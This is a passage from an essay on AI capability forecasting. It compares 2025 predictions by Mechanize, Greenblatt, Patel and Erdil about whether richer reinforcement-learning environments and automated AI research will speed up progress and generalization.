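None of these measurements isolates the effect of environment building. METR's doubling could come from better environments, faster experiments, fewer failed training runs or all three. Faster environment building could explain the doubling on its own only if it had previously taken up at least half of Anthropic's development cycle. Better tasks could have contributed in other ways, but the public figures don't show how much.

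### Two forecasts from 2025

Mechanize's founders expected better environments to give models much broader abilities. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) accept that RL at the time produced models that were good at their training tasks and poor at unfamiliar ones. They blame the data, because environments often had no internet access, at most two collaborators and a version of Slack that couldn't search messages. They argue that a person who learned software engineering under those conditions would also develop narrow skills.

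*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) bases its forecast on the history of language models. Training on small collections of text produced narrow systems, while training on vast ones produced models such as GPT-3, which could pick up new tasks from a few examples. The essay predicts that RL will follow the same course as environments become richer and more varied, until models can learn from their successes and failures in real jobs.

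Greenblatt agreed that environments would improve and that this would matter a great deal, but did not expect it to push progress above its existing trend. Better environments had probably driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 already. A steady trend depends on many advances that each look exceptional to the people working on them. Moving a lab's staff to environment building also takes them away from other work that is nearly as useful. Greenblatt thought a breakthrough in environment quality was possible but unlikely.

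By late 2026, progress was faster than the trend at Anthropic, and perhaps by a smaller margin across the industry. This counts against Greenblatt's broader expectation of a fairly steady pace. It doesn't refute his narrower claim about environments, because METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research in general. Greenblatt also said that AI-built environments could produce faster-than-exponential progress, but he expected the effect to build up gradually and to be hard to see in the overall figures.

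Mechanize's forecast has been more accurate for some kinds of work than for others. Models have improved enormously at programming and mathematics, and Millidge already saw generalization from RL in September 2026. Epoch AI dates a clear acceleration in the measures it examined to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but that acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. Patel said in November that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't do his video editor's job. Models can do a wider range of work than they could in 2025, but they don't yet have the general ability to learn a new job that Mechanize described.

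It is also unclear whether labs have tested Mechanize's forecast. They have far more environments than in 2025, but many are bug-fixing tasks and small simulated applications, which are much simpler than the long, crowded projects Mechanize had in mind. If models trained on these simpler environments failed to generalize, that would not settle whether the forecast is right.

### The case for rapid acceleration

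Patel argued in November that AI can get around the shortage of realistic environments by becoming very good at AI research, where a lab can repeat experiments as often as its compute allows, without first learning law or politics from simulations. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He then expects a year of automated research to bring as much progress as the period from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

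Patel's main evidence is mathematics. AI systems went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026, without showing much ability to open up new areas of the subject. Patel thinks AI research depends even less on that ability, because a lab mainly wants to know whether a change makes training work better. Improvements found on narrow tests have also carried over to other tasks before. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, for translation, and it turned out to work for general text and images too.

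If Patel is right, automated environment building would matter most for training models to do AI research, and might matter less later. With a learning method that needed only a few attempts, a model could learn from a single real court case, so labs wouldn't have to build a thousand simulated ones. But labs would still have to find that method with limited compute for experiments. They would also have to decide whether a model's gains on tests reflected the abilities they wanted, which was Cindy Wu's objection.

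Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and helped write its optimistic essays of 2025, expects slower progress than Patel does. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game sold on Steam and to fold laundry with robots at roughly human speed. Video games are close to ideal RL environments because a model can restart them at any time and read its score from the screen. Folding laundry will be a harder test of how well skills learned in simulation transfer, because no two piles are the same.
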